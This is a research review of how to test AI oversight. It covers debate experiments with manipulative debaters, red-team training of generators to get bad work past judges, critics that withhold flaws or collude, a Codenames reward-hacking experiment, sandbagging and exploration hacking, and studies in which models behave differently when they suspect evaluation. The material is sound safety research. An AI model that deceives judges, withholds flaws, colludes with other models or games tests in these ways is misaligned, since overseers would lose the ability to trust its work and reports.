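Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether misleading rhetoric could sway human judges. They had language models debate which of two suspects was guilty in detective stories with known solutions. In some debates, one side tried to manipulate the judge by exploiting first impressions, arguing with logical fallacies, using unnecessary jargon or speaking at greater length. That side sometimes accused the real culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect. The debaters were told not to invent facts, so fact-checking alone wouldn't have exposed the manipulation.

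Each of 369 participants judged one debate. The manipulation moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The experiment was too small to establish an effect for any single style. The average may also overstate the effect of ordinary rhetoric, because the researchers kept only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges.

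Only 30% of participants correctly identified the manipulated side. Those who did sided with it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Among participants who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time and the others 46%. This fits the advice to check concrete claims and ignore how well someone argues, but it doesn't prove that looking at physical evidence made people more accurate.

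People seem better able to resist a misleading debater when an honest one argues against it. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, one debater always defended a false statement and the other a true one. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate, but it didn't improve when they consulted a single adviser who argued for one answer. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also found that people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate than after hearing from an adviser who was wrong half the time. AI judges benefited less consistently. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance.

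AI judges can be misled even when they can check what they are told. In *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), judges could inspect both an agent's work and the environment it had worked in. A single confident statement of the wrong verdict still overturned many of their correct verdicts, with every model and on all five datasets. The proprietary models changed their verdicts more often when they investigated more, because they looked for ways to justify the statement instead of testing it. *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* (2026) describes AI moderators that had correctly ruled against a user and then received a deceptive appeal. Some apologised or began to reverse the decision, but didn't complete the reversal.

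A judge's expertise is only a partial defence against an untrustworthy critic. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in an AI system's assessments of teaching videos and had experts review the assessments. The experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct assessments. They caught 51% of the false positives but only 40% of the false negatives, which are the errors most like an omission.

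No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have directly tested the most important case, where judges must find a serious flaw in an AI model's work that the critique they are given deliberately leaves out. Researchers know how to produce such critiques. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) used language models to make people's critiques of video captions inaccurate or incomplete, but it tested how this affected a model's revisions of the captions, and no judge had to reach a verdict.

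### Material for testing critics and judges

The missing experiment requires work whose flaws researchers already know in detail. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides five datasets of long solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, with some further questions on law and surgery. Most of the flawed solutions come with notes on where the error is or what is wrong, so researchers can test separately whether a critic reaches the right verdict and whether it names the actual error.

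The table gives the best result any tested model achieved. F1 in the first column of figures measures how well the model recognised correct solutions.

| Material | Verdict (F1) | Actual error named | Comparison for naming the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 0.94 | 80% | 34%, one clinician |
| Graduate-level science | 0.80 | 69% | 79%, model that also saw a correct solution |
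| Mathematics and other theorem-based questions | 0.87 | 87% | 91%, model that also saw a correct solution |
| Surgery, sentence by sentence | 0.94 | 82% | 85%, majority of three clinicians |
| Arguments about whether a program is correct | 0.97 | 77% | 60%, human experts |
| Arguments with the right verdict but faulty reasons | not tested | 40% | 26%, human experts |

Judging solutions well didn't guarantee explaining their errors well. On the science questions, GPT-4o judged solutions about as well as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini but was worse at naming the error. Saunders and colleagues found a similar discrimination-critique gap in older models.

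The bottom row is closest to the problem of a misleading critic. Its arguments correctly call a program right or wrong but give faulty reasons, and both models and people usually failed to identify the fault in the reasoning. A judge who sees only that a critic's verdicts are usually right could easily come to trust it even if it names the wrong flaws. The low human score may also mean that experts disagree about what counts as the main fault.

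The sentence-by-sentence material would suit an experiment on omission. Researchers could choose a solution with one serious error and one minor one, and write a critique that mentions only the minor error. They could then compare judges who read this critique with judges who read a full critique and judges who read none. The group with no critique is needed to show whether the true but minor complaint made judges less likely to find the serious error.

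Recchia and colleagues caution that some of the flaws are artificial and may differ from those a deceptive model would produce. They also used a Claude model to decide whether a critic had named the right error, which could favour certain styles of explanation. Models from 2025 already matched or beat the human experts on most of the datasets, so they are now more useful for testing whether a critic can help a weaker judge than for finding the limits of the strongest critics.

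## Whether adversarial tests can show that the arrangement holds

Tests with known flaws measure how well critics and judges handle mistakes that somebody chose in advance, but a generator in training can discover other mistakes that they miss. In 2023, the AI safety researchers Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt proposed searching for such mistakes deliberately. Developers would test an oversight process, rather than predict whether it is good enough, by training a model to do work that they know is bad but that the process approves. If they succeed, they have found a weakness to repair, and if they try hard and fail, they have some reason to trust the process.

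In adversarial evaluation of oversight, a red team (a group that attacks its own side's defences) looks for models that make the checking process fail. In most other adversarial testing, testers look for inputs that make a model misbehave.

### Local adequacy

Shlegeris and Greenblatt call an oversight process locally adequate for a particular model in a particular setting if it can identify the model's harmful actions there, at least when the model knows they are harmful. The last condition excludes shared blind spots. "Locally" means that the result applies only to the model and setting tested. A process that works for reviewing code may not work for medical advice, so developers would repeat the test for each use and each new model. They then wouldn't have to assume that results from weak models carry over to strong ones, an assumption that is a problem for many of the experiments with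 critics.

In the simplest version, the developers have both the oversight process and a reliable measure of how good the work really is. They train the model on the reward

*R* = α*R*<sub>oversight</sub> − (1 − α)*R*<sub>true</sub>,

where α is between 0 and 1. At α = 1, this is ordinary training. As α falls, the model earns more for work that is truly bad, even if this costs it some approval.

The developers train several models with different values of α and keep those that earn about as much approval from the oversight process as an ordinary model. The worst of these shows how bad a model could be without the process detecting it. Suppose ordinary training runs score between 80 and 84, and the true quality of their work is about 78. If the red team produces a model that scores 81 but has a true quality of 35, a developer who sees only the score can't tell it from an ordinary model.

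A more common experiment, called sandwiching, trains a model on a weak judge's rewards and then has a stronger judge assess the result. A good result shows that this training run went well, but the weak judge might not have noticed if it had gone badly. A misaligned model could also behave well during the experiment to make the method look safe. Shlegeris and Greenblatt recommend both kinds of test, because sandwiching can reveal improvements that come from a model's own good tendencies rather than from better checking.

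### How testers know that the work is bad

The red team needs to know when the oversight process has approved bad work. Developers can find this out by checking a sample of the work more thoroughly than they could check all of it. If a judge normally has ten minutes for each program, specialists could spend a day on each of a few dozen.

They can also replace the real harm with a visible stand-in. Suppose developers worry that a model will hide a security hole in the code that runs their data centre. The red team could reward the model for writing code that passes review and then deletes a certain file on a server the model has no permission to use. Anyone can see whether the file is gone. The substitution is fair if the difficult part, getting unauthorised access past the reviewers, is the same in both cases.

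When a field is too new for even the expert judges to know the right answers, testers can run the experiment in a field where the answers are known. For example, mathematicians working in a new subfield may not be able to tell whether a model is deliberately giving them bad research advice. Testers could instead choose an established subfield, have mathematicians who know little about it judge the model's advice, and get the true answers from specialists. For political forecasts, they could use a past situation and show the judges only what people knew at the time.

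The red team can sometimes show that the process fails without knowing the right answer. It can train two copies of a model to satisfy the process while contradicting each other. If both copies win approval, the process has approved at least one wrong answer. Failing to produce such a pair is less informative, because the process might push every model toward the same wrong answer.

These methods can be combined with AI help. In a 2026 study, Anthropic used a language model with access to extra information as a substitute for the true answer on tasks that have no clear one.

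### Why a failed attack is evidence

Training directly rewards the red team's model for bad work that wins approval. If the resulting model can't fool the process, an equally capable model that is misaligned for some other reason probably can't either.

How much a failed attack proves depends on how good the red team is. The failure is like silence from a critic that never raises false alarms, so the formula for a critic's silence applies too. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a serious weakness before the test. If the red team would find nine in ten such weaknesses, a failed attack lowers that chance to about 9%. If it would find only three in ten, the chance is still about 41%.

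Researchers working on image classifiers faced this problem earlier. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) points out that an attack can fail because the classifier is robust or because the attack is weak, and proposes a test of the attack itself. Developers of critics could similarly test their red team by giving it a process with a known weakness, such as a judge who ignores every objection about passwords. If the red team can't exploit that weakness, its failure against the real process is little evidence that the process is sound.

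### When the critics might collude

So far, the checking process has stayed fixed while the red team changes the generator. An AI critic complicates this, because the checking process then includes a trained model that might itself be misaligned.

Shlegeris and Greenblatt suggest testing the whole system at once. The red team would have to produce a set of models that all earn about as much reward as ordinary ones but together let known bad work through. Without the condition on reward, the red team could submit a critic that never criticizes anything. That critic would defeat the process, but ordinary training would presumably have corrected it.

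They spent a couple of days trying to turn this into an exact procedure, but every formal version they came up with had a counterexample. The counterexamples seemed unrealistic to them, so they thought people might be able to judge by common sense whether a red team had demonstrated a real problem. This seems workable for a flagrant case, such as a critic that approves every backdoor written by one generator. Common sense is less help when the models earn slightly less reward than usual and let slightly more bad work through, because ordinary training runs also differ by small amounts.

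Shlegeris later expressed regret that there was still little experimental research on the idea.

### A word game with flawed judges

*Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* (2025) reports one of the few experiments, which uses a simplified version of the party game Codenames. The generator, a language model with 7 billion parameters, sees six good words and four bad ones and gives a one-word clue. A fixed program then guesses words in order of their similarity to the clue, stopping when it reaches a bad one. The true score is the number of good words it guesses.

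Suppose the clue is "ocean" and the program gives the closest words these similarities:

| Word | Similarity to "ocean" | Type |
|---|---|---|
| whale | 0.8 | good |
| wave | 0.7 | good |
| beach | 0.6 | good |
| desert | 0.5 | bad |
| salt | 0.4 | good |
| piano | 0.3 | bad |

The program guesses "whale", "wave" and "beach" and then stops at "desert", so the true score is 3. A flawless judge gets the same score by finding the bad word closest to the clue and counting the good words that are closer.

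The researchers wrote simple programs to act as judges with different flaws:

- The lazy judge ignores two of the six good words, so it sometimes gives too low a score.
- The negligent judge ignores two of the four bad words. If it overlooks "desert" but not "piano", it also counts "salt" and gives a score of 4.
- The biased judge halves the similarity of two bad words. If "desert" is one of them, its similarity drops to 0.25, and the judge again counts "salt".

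They then gave the judge two kinds of help. In consultancy, the generator lists the good words it expects the clue to pick out, and the judge decides whether the program would guess all of them. This makes up for laziness, because the judge no longer has to go through every good word. In the other, a critic trained alongside the generator makes three objections to the list, each claiming that a particular bad word will come before a particular good one. The judge rejects the list if any objection is right.

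If the generator lists "salt", for instance, the critic can object that "desert" comes first. The negligent judge would have overlooked "desert" on its own, but now it only has to compare the two words. The biased judge compares 0.25 with 0.4 and wrongly dismisses the objection.

To test each arrangement, the researchers trained generators with and without an incentive to mislead, then evaluated them on 4,096 random games. The incentive was extra reward, based on how far the flawed judge's reward exceeded what a flawless judge would have given.

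| Arrangement | Judge's flaw | True score, ordinary reward | True score, reward for misleading | Judge's accuracy, ordinary reward | Judge's accuracy, reward for misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | None | 3.29 | 3.29 | 100% | 100% |
| Judge alone | Lazy | 3.06 | 2.71 | 49% | 66% |
| Judge alone | Negligent | 2.78 | 1.73 | 43% | 25% |
| Judge alone | Biased | 2.69 | 1.46 | 41% | 22% |
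| Consultancy | Negligent | 2.70 | 2.35 | 71% | 67% |
| Critic | Negligent | 2.95 | 2.87 | 91% | 91% |
| Critic | Biased | 2.60 | 2.40 | 72% | 65% |

When the negligent judge worked alone, the incentive to mislead lowered the true score from 2.78 to 1.73, but the judge's estimate fell only slightly, from 4.22 to 4.00. A developer watching only the judge's scores would hardly have noticed that the clues had become much worse. With a critic, the true score fell only from 2.95 to 2.87.

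The results also show why the adversarial test is useful. Under ordinary training, the negligent judge's generator did almost as well without a critic (2.78) as with one (2.95), so a developer might have concluded that the critic added little. The reward for misleading the judge widened the gap to more than a point.

### How much the word game shows about critics

The researchers designed the critic to make up for the judge's negligence, and they note that the code guarantees this. Once a critic supplies the objections, a negligent judge behaves exactly like a flawless one. The experiment therefore tested only whether a generator could learn to exploit the critic's mistakes. The critic held up well, and it reduced the judge's work to an average of 2.25 comparisons per clue, from 8.96 for a flawless judge working alone.

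The judge's 91% accuracy makes the arrangement look more reliable than it was. With a critic, the generator learned to list either no words or all six. If it always did one or the other, the average scores imply that the judge accepted a six-word list in about 13% of games, and that the list was correct in only about 4% of all games. So when none of the critic's objections to a six-word list held up, the list was still wrong about two times in three. The true score stayed high because it depends on the clue, not on the generator's claims about it. For a judge relying on those claims, the critic's failure to find a valid objection would have been weak evidence.

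The game also leaves out one of the main difficulties with real critics. In a comment published with the experiment, a reader pointed out that a critique can never be too persuasive in this setting. The best objection always names the bad word that determines the true score, and the judge can check it with one comparison. In a real code review, a critic might raise a false objection that takes an hour to disprove.

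Critics didn't make the biased judge more accurate. Under the reward for misleading, its accuracy was 65% with a critic, the same as with consultancy. The researchers suggest that combining several people's judgments might help if their biases differ, but they see no easy remedy for a bias that everyone shares.

Only the generator was adversarial. The critic had no incentive to withhold an objection or protect the generator, so the experiment tested for hidden flaws but not for withheld criticism or collusion.

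### A test of all three threats

A fuller test would train hostile generators and hostile critics, separately and together, and measure how many flawed outputs the judge approves. For code review, it could compare four pairs of models:

| Generator's training | Critic's training | Threat |
|---|---|---|
| Write good code | Report flaws | None, for comparison |
| Write bad code that wins approval | Report flaws | Deceptive generator |
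| Write good code | Leave out serious flaws while keeping its usual reward | Withholding |
| Write bad code that wins approval | Leave out this generator's serious flaws while keeping its usual reward | Collusion |

Testing a hostile generator and a hostile critic separately can miss how much worse the judge does when both are hostile. Suppose the judge approves 5% of flawed programs when neither is hostile, 10% when only the generator is, and 12% when only the critic is. Developers might accept those rates, even though the judge would approve 70% when both are hostile. The generator may have learned to write only the kinds of flaw that the critic doesn't report.

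The critic has to keep its usual reward for the same reason that Shlegeris and Greenblatt's models had to keep theirs. The comment on the word game proposes a reward of this sort for studying deliberate underperformance. It would reward the model for lowering the true score as far as possible and penalise it only if the judge's score fell below a set floor.

How many flaws a critic can withhold without detection depends on the lowest score that counts as normal. Suppose an honest critic gets one point for each confirmed flaw and usually earns 76 to 84 points on 100 flawed programs. A critic that could earn 80 can withhold four flaws and stay within that range, and those could be the four most serious. It can withhold more if it makes up the points with minor complaints. Giving more points for serious flaws would help, but only if the judge can tell which flaws are serious.

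To test for collusion, the red team should train some pairs of models together and others separately. If models trained separately still let bad work through when paired, as in the LessWrong essay's example, blocking messages between them wouldn't help.

The testers also need to distinguish withheld flaws from shared blind spots. To help with this, they can compare the critic with a copy saved before the hostile training, which developers usually don't have. If the earlier copy reports a flaw and the hostile critic doesn't, the hostile critic has either withheld it or lost the ability to find it. A short period of retraining could help show which, since a critic that quickly starts reporting such flaws again probably still had the ability.

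As in the proposed experiment on omission, some judges should see no critique. No judge should know which pair of models they are checking.

If the testers also want to detect collusion directly, they have to keep other cues from revealing it to the detector. The best detector tested in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) perfectly separated colluding agents from ones that refused (AUROC 1.00) when the instruction to collude was present, but did only somewhat better than chance (0.61) without it. A joint test should therefore include critics that are told to collude and refuse, critics that can choose whether to collude, and critics that learned to collude in training and receive no instruction. It should also score the detector before the judge gives a verdict, because the verdict alone could reveal the collusion.

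A test like this would be expensive, and it still wouldn't be the exact procedure that Shlegeris and Greenblatt were looking for. Somebody has to choose how far the critic's reward may fall and which flaws count as serious, and different choices could change the result.

### Weak attacks and poor stand-ins

The word game includes an example of a weak red team. Besides training language models, the researchers used a simple search that sampled many possible clues and kept the one with the highest reward. With a biased judge and a critic, the reward for misleading lowered the trained generator's true score only from 2.60 to 2.40. It lowered the search's true score from 2.25 to 1.16, and the judge was then right in only 13% of games. Developers who had tried only the trained generator would have seriously underestimated the danger of a biased judge.

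The researchers don't know why the search did so much more damage. It may have exploited random quirks in the program that measures similarity. The search never managed to exploit a negligent judge that had a critic, but in that case it also chose the best objection for the critic every time, so the critic made no mistakes.

AI systems that monitor other agents can also look safer than they are. *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that one such system missed at most 0.5% of harmful actions in standard tests but up to 23% when the attackers prepared better.

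A stand-in for the real harm can make a test misleading even when the red team is strong. Deleting a file is conspicuous, and a critic that always reports it might still approve a program that generates slightly predictable passwords. The test would then be too reassuring, because the stand-in would be harder to get past the critic than the real harm. If the stand-in were easier to get past the critic, developers would spend time fixing a weakness that didn't matter.

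Shlegeris and Greenblatt also rely on testers to imagine how a model might deceive them. They think coming up with a deception is much easier than carrying one out, so people could probably anticipate deceptions by models somewhat more capable than themselves, though not indefinitely as models improve. CriticGPT had trouble with kinds of bug that people rarely inserted, which suggests that testers already leave gaps in their tests.

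*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) presents a theoretical version of this worry. It describes an evaluator by the cases it can tell apart. If a safe program and a dangerous one look identical to the evaluator, it cannot grade them differently. Adding a second evaluator helps only if it can separate some cases that the first confuses. A larger panel of specialists with the same training may therefore provide no better ground truth than a few of them would.

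### Models that hold back during the test

Shlegeris and Greenblatt test what a model could get past the judge if it tried. They don't hide the test from the model, because it can learn to get things past the judge even if it knows that the situation is artificial. A model's suspicion that it is being tested is therefore less of a problem for their test than for one that only observes how a model behaves.

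But a misaligned model might recognise a weakness and avoid exploiting it, so that developers don't repair it. This would be exploration hacking aimed at the red team. Shlegeris and Greenblatt expect training to bring out a model's abilities in most important settings, except when the behaviour is extremely rare. Suppose all copies of a model would recognise a secret phrase as a signal to stop cooperating. If no copy says the phrase during the test, training can't reward saying it.

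Mahran is more pessimistic about what behaviour alone can establish. A sufficiently capable model can imitate a weaker one exactly, and an evaluator that sees only its behaviour can't tell the difference. Behavioural tests can therefore show that a model has an ability, but they can't show that it lacks one without the model's cooperation. The same limit applies when a red team fails, because its failure is evidence that the model lacks an ability.

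Unlike questioning, training may take away the model's control over how well it performs. In the UK AI Security Institute's sandbagging contest, the investigators found it easier to remove deliberate underperformance than to detect it. Jang and colleagues overcame exploration hacking by fine-tuning on a weaker model's demonstrations. A red team could use both findings by training its model on successful attacks written by people or other models before rewarding it for finding new ones. If the model still found no new attacks, deliberate restraint would be a less likely explanation, though attacks that only the strongest model could invent would remain a problem.

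### Models that suspect a test

In a joint test, suspicion of being tested is a bigger problem in the ordinary generator and critic than in the hostile ones. The ordinary pair is meant to show behavior in normal use, so the comparison fails if that suspicion changes how the pair behaves.

Current models often suspect that they are being tested. In one test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 in 96% of runs considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) say that some are weakening faster than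 they had expected.

A model that considers whether it is being tested may still behave normally. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a stricter measure from Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2. In 43% of Mythos 5.2 transcripts and 36% of Opus 5.5 transcripts, an AI judge found internal signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this had influenced a real choice. But cheema notes that Anthropic says little about whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

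The clearest sign that models behave better when they think they are being tested comes from a small experiment posted on a forum. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task designed to tempt them into cheating. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same sentence made almost no difference to the earlier Fable 5.1, with rates of 57% and 53%. peralice calls the result very tentative, and it comes from a single task.

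Suspecting a test can also make a model look worse than it does in real use. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models responded to warnings in a safety test and in similar real sessions with OpenAI's coding agent. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six respected the warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models also wrote that they were being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real sessions.

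The models' beliefs about the test's purpose seem to have mattered more than whether they noticed they were being tested. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that it measured respect for warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it measured resistance to malicious instructions, presumably because they treated the warning as an attack. The test cases only approximately matched real ones, and six models are a small sample.

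A critic could make the same kind of mistake. If it thinks the testers are counting false alarms, it may leave out flaws it isn't sure about, and if it thinks they have planted backdoors, it may report every oddity. Its score would then partly reflect its guess about the test. Developers can't correct for this by assuming that critics always behave better when they suspect a test.

More realistic material would help, such as real programs whose bugs were found only later. But OpenAI warns, according to Infobae, that inconsistent tool responses can reveal even simulations based on real conversations as tests, and that an environment realistic enough for one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Anthropic acknowledges that its models could be recognising tests more consistently than researchers believe, Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow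 more capable*.

Redwood Research suggests measuring how well a model can notice tests and conceal its reasoning, and using the results to decide how much to discount a good score. Bad behaviour should be discounted less. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which followed a security incident during one of the UK AI Security Institute's own evaluations, advises evaluators to treat undesired behaviour as important evidence even if the model reasons that the situation is simulated. Mythos 5 had often given invalid reasons for believing that its targets weren't real people. A critic could similarly mistake code that people are going to use for an exercise, and withhold a serious flaw in it.
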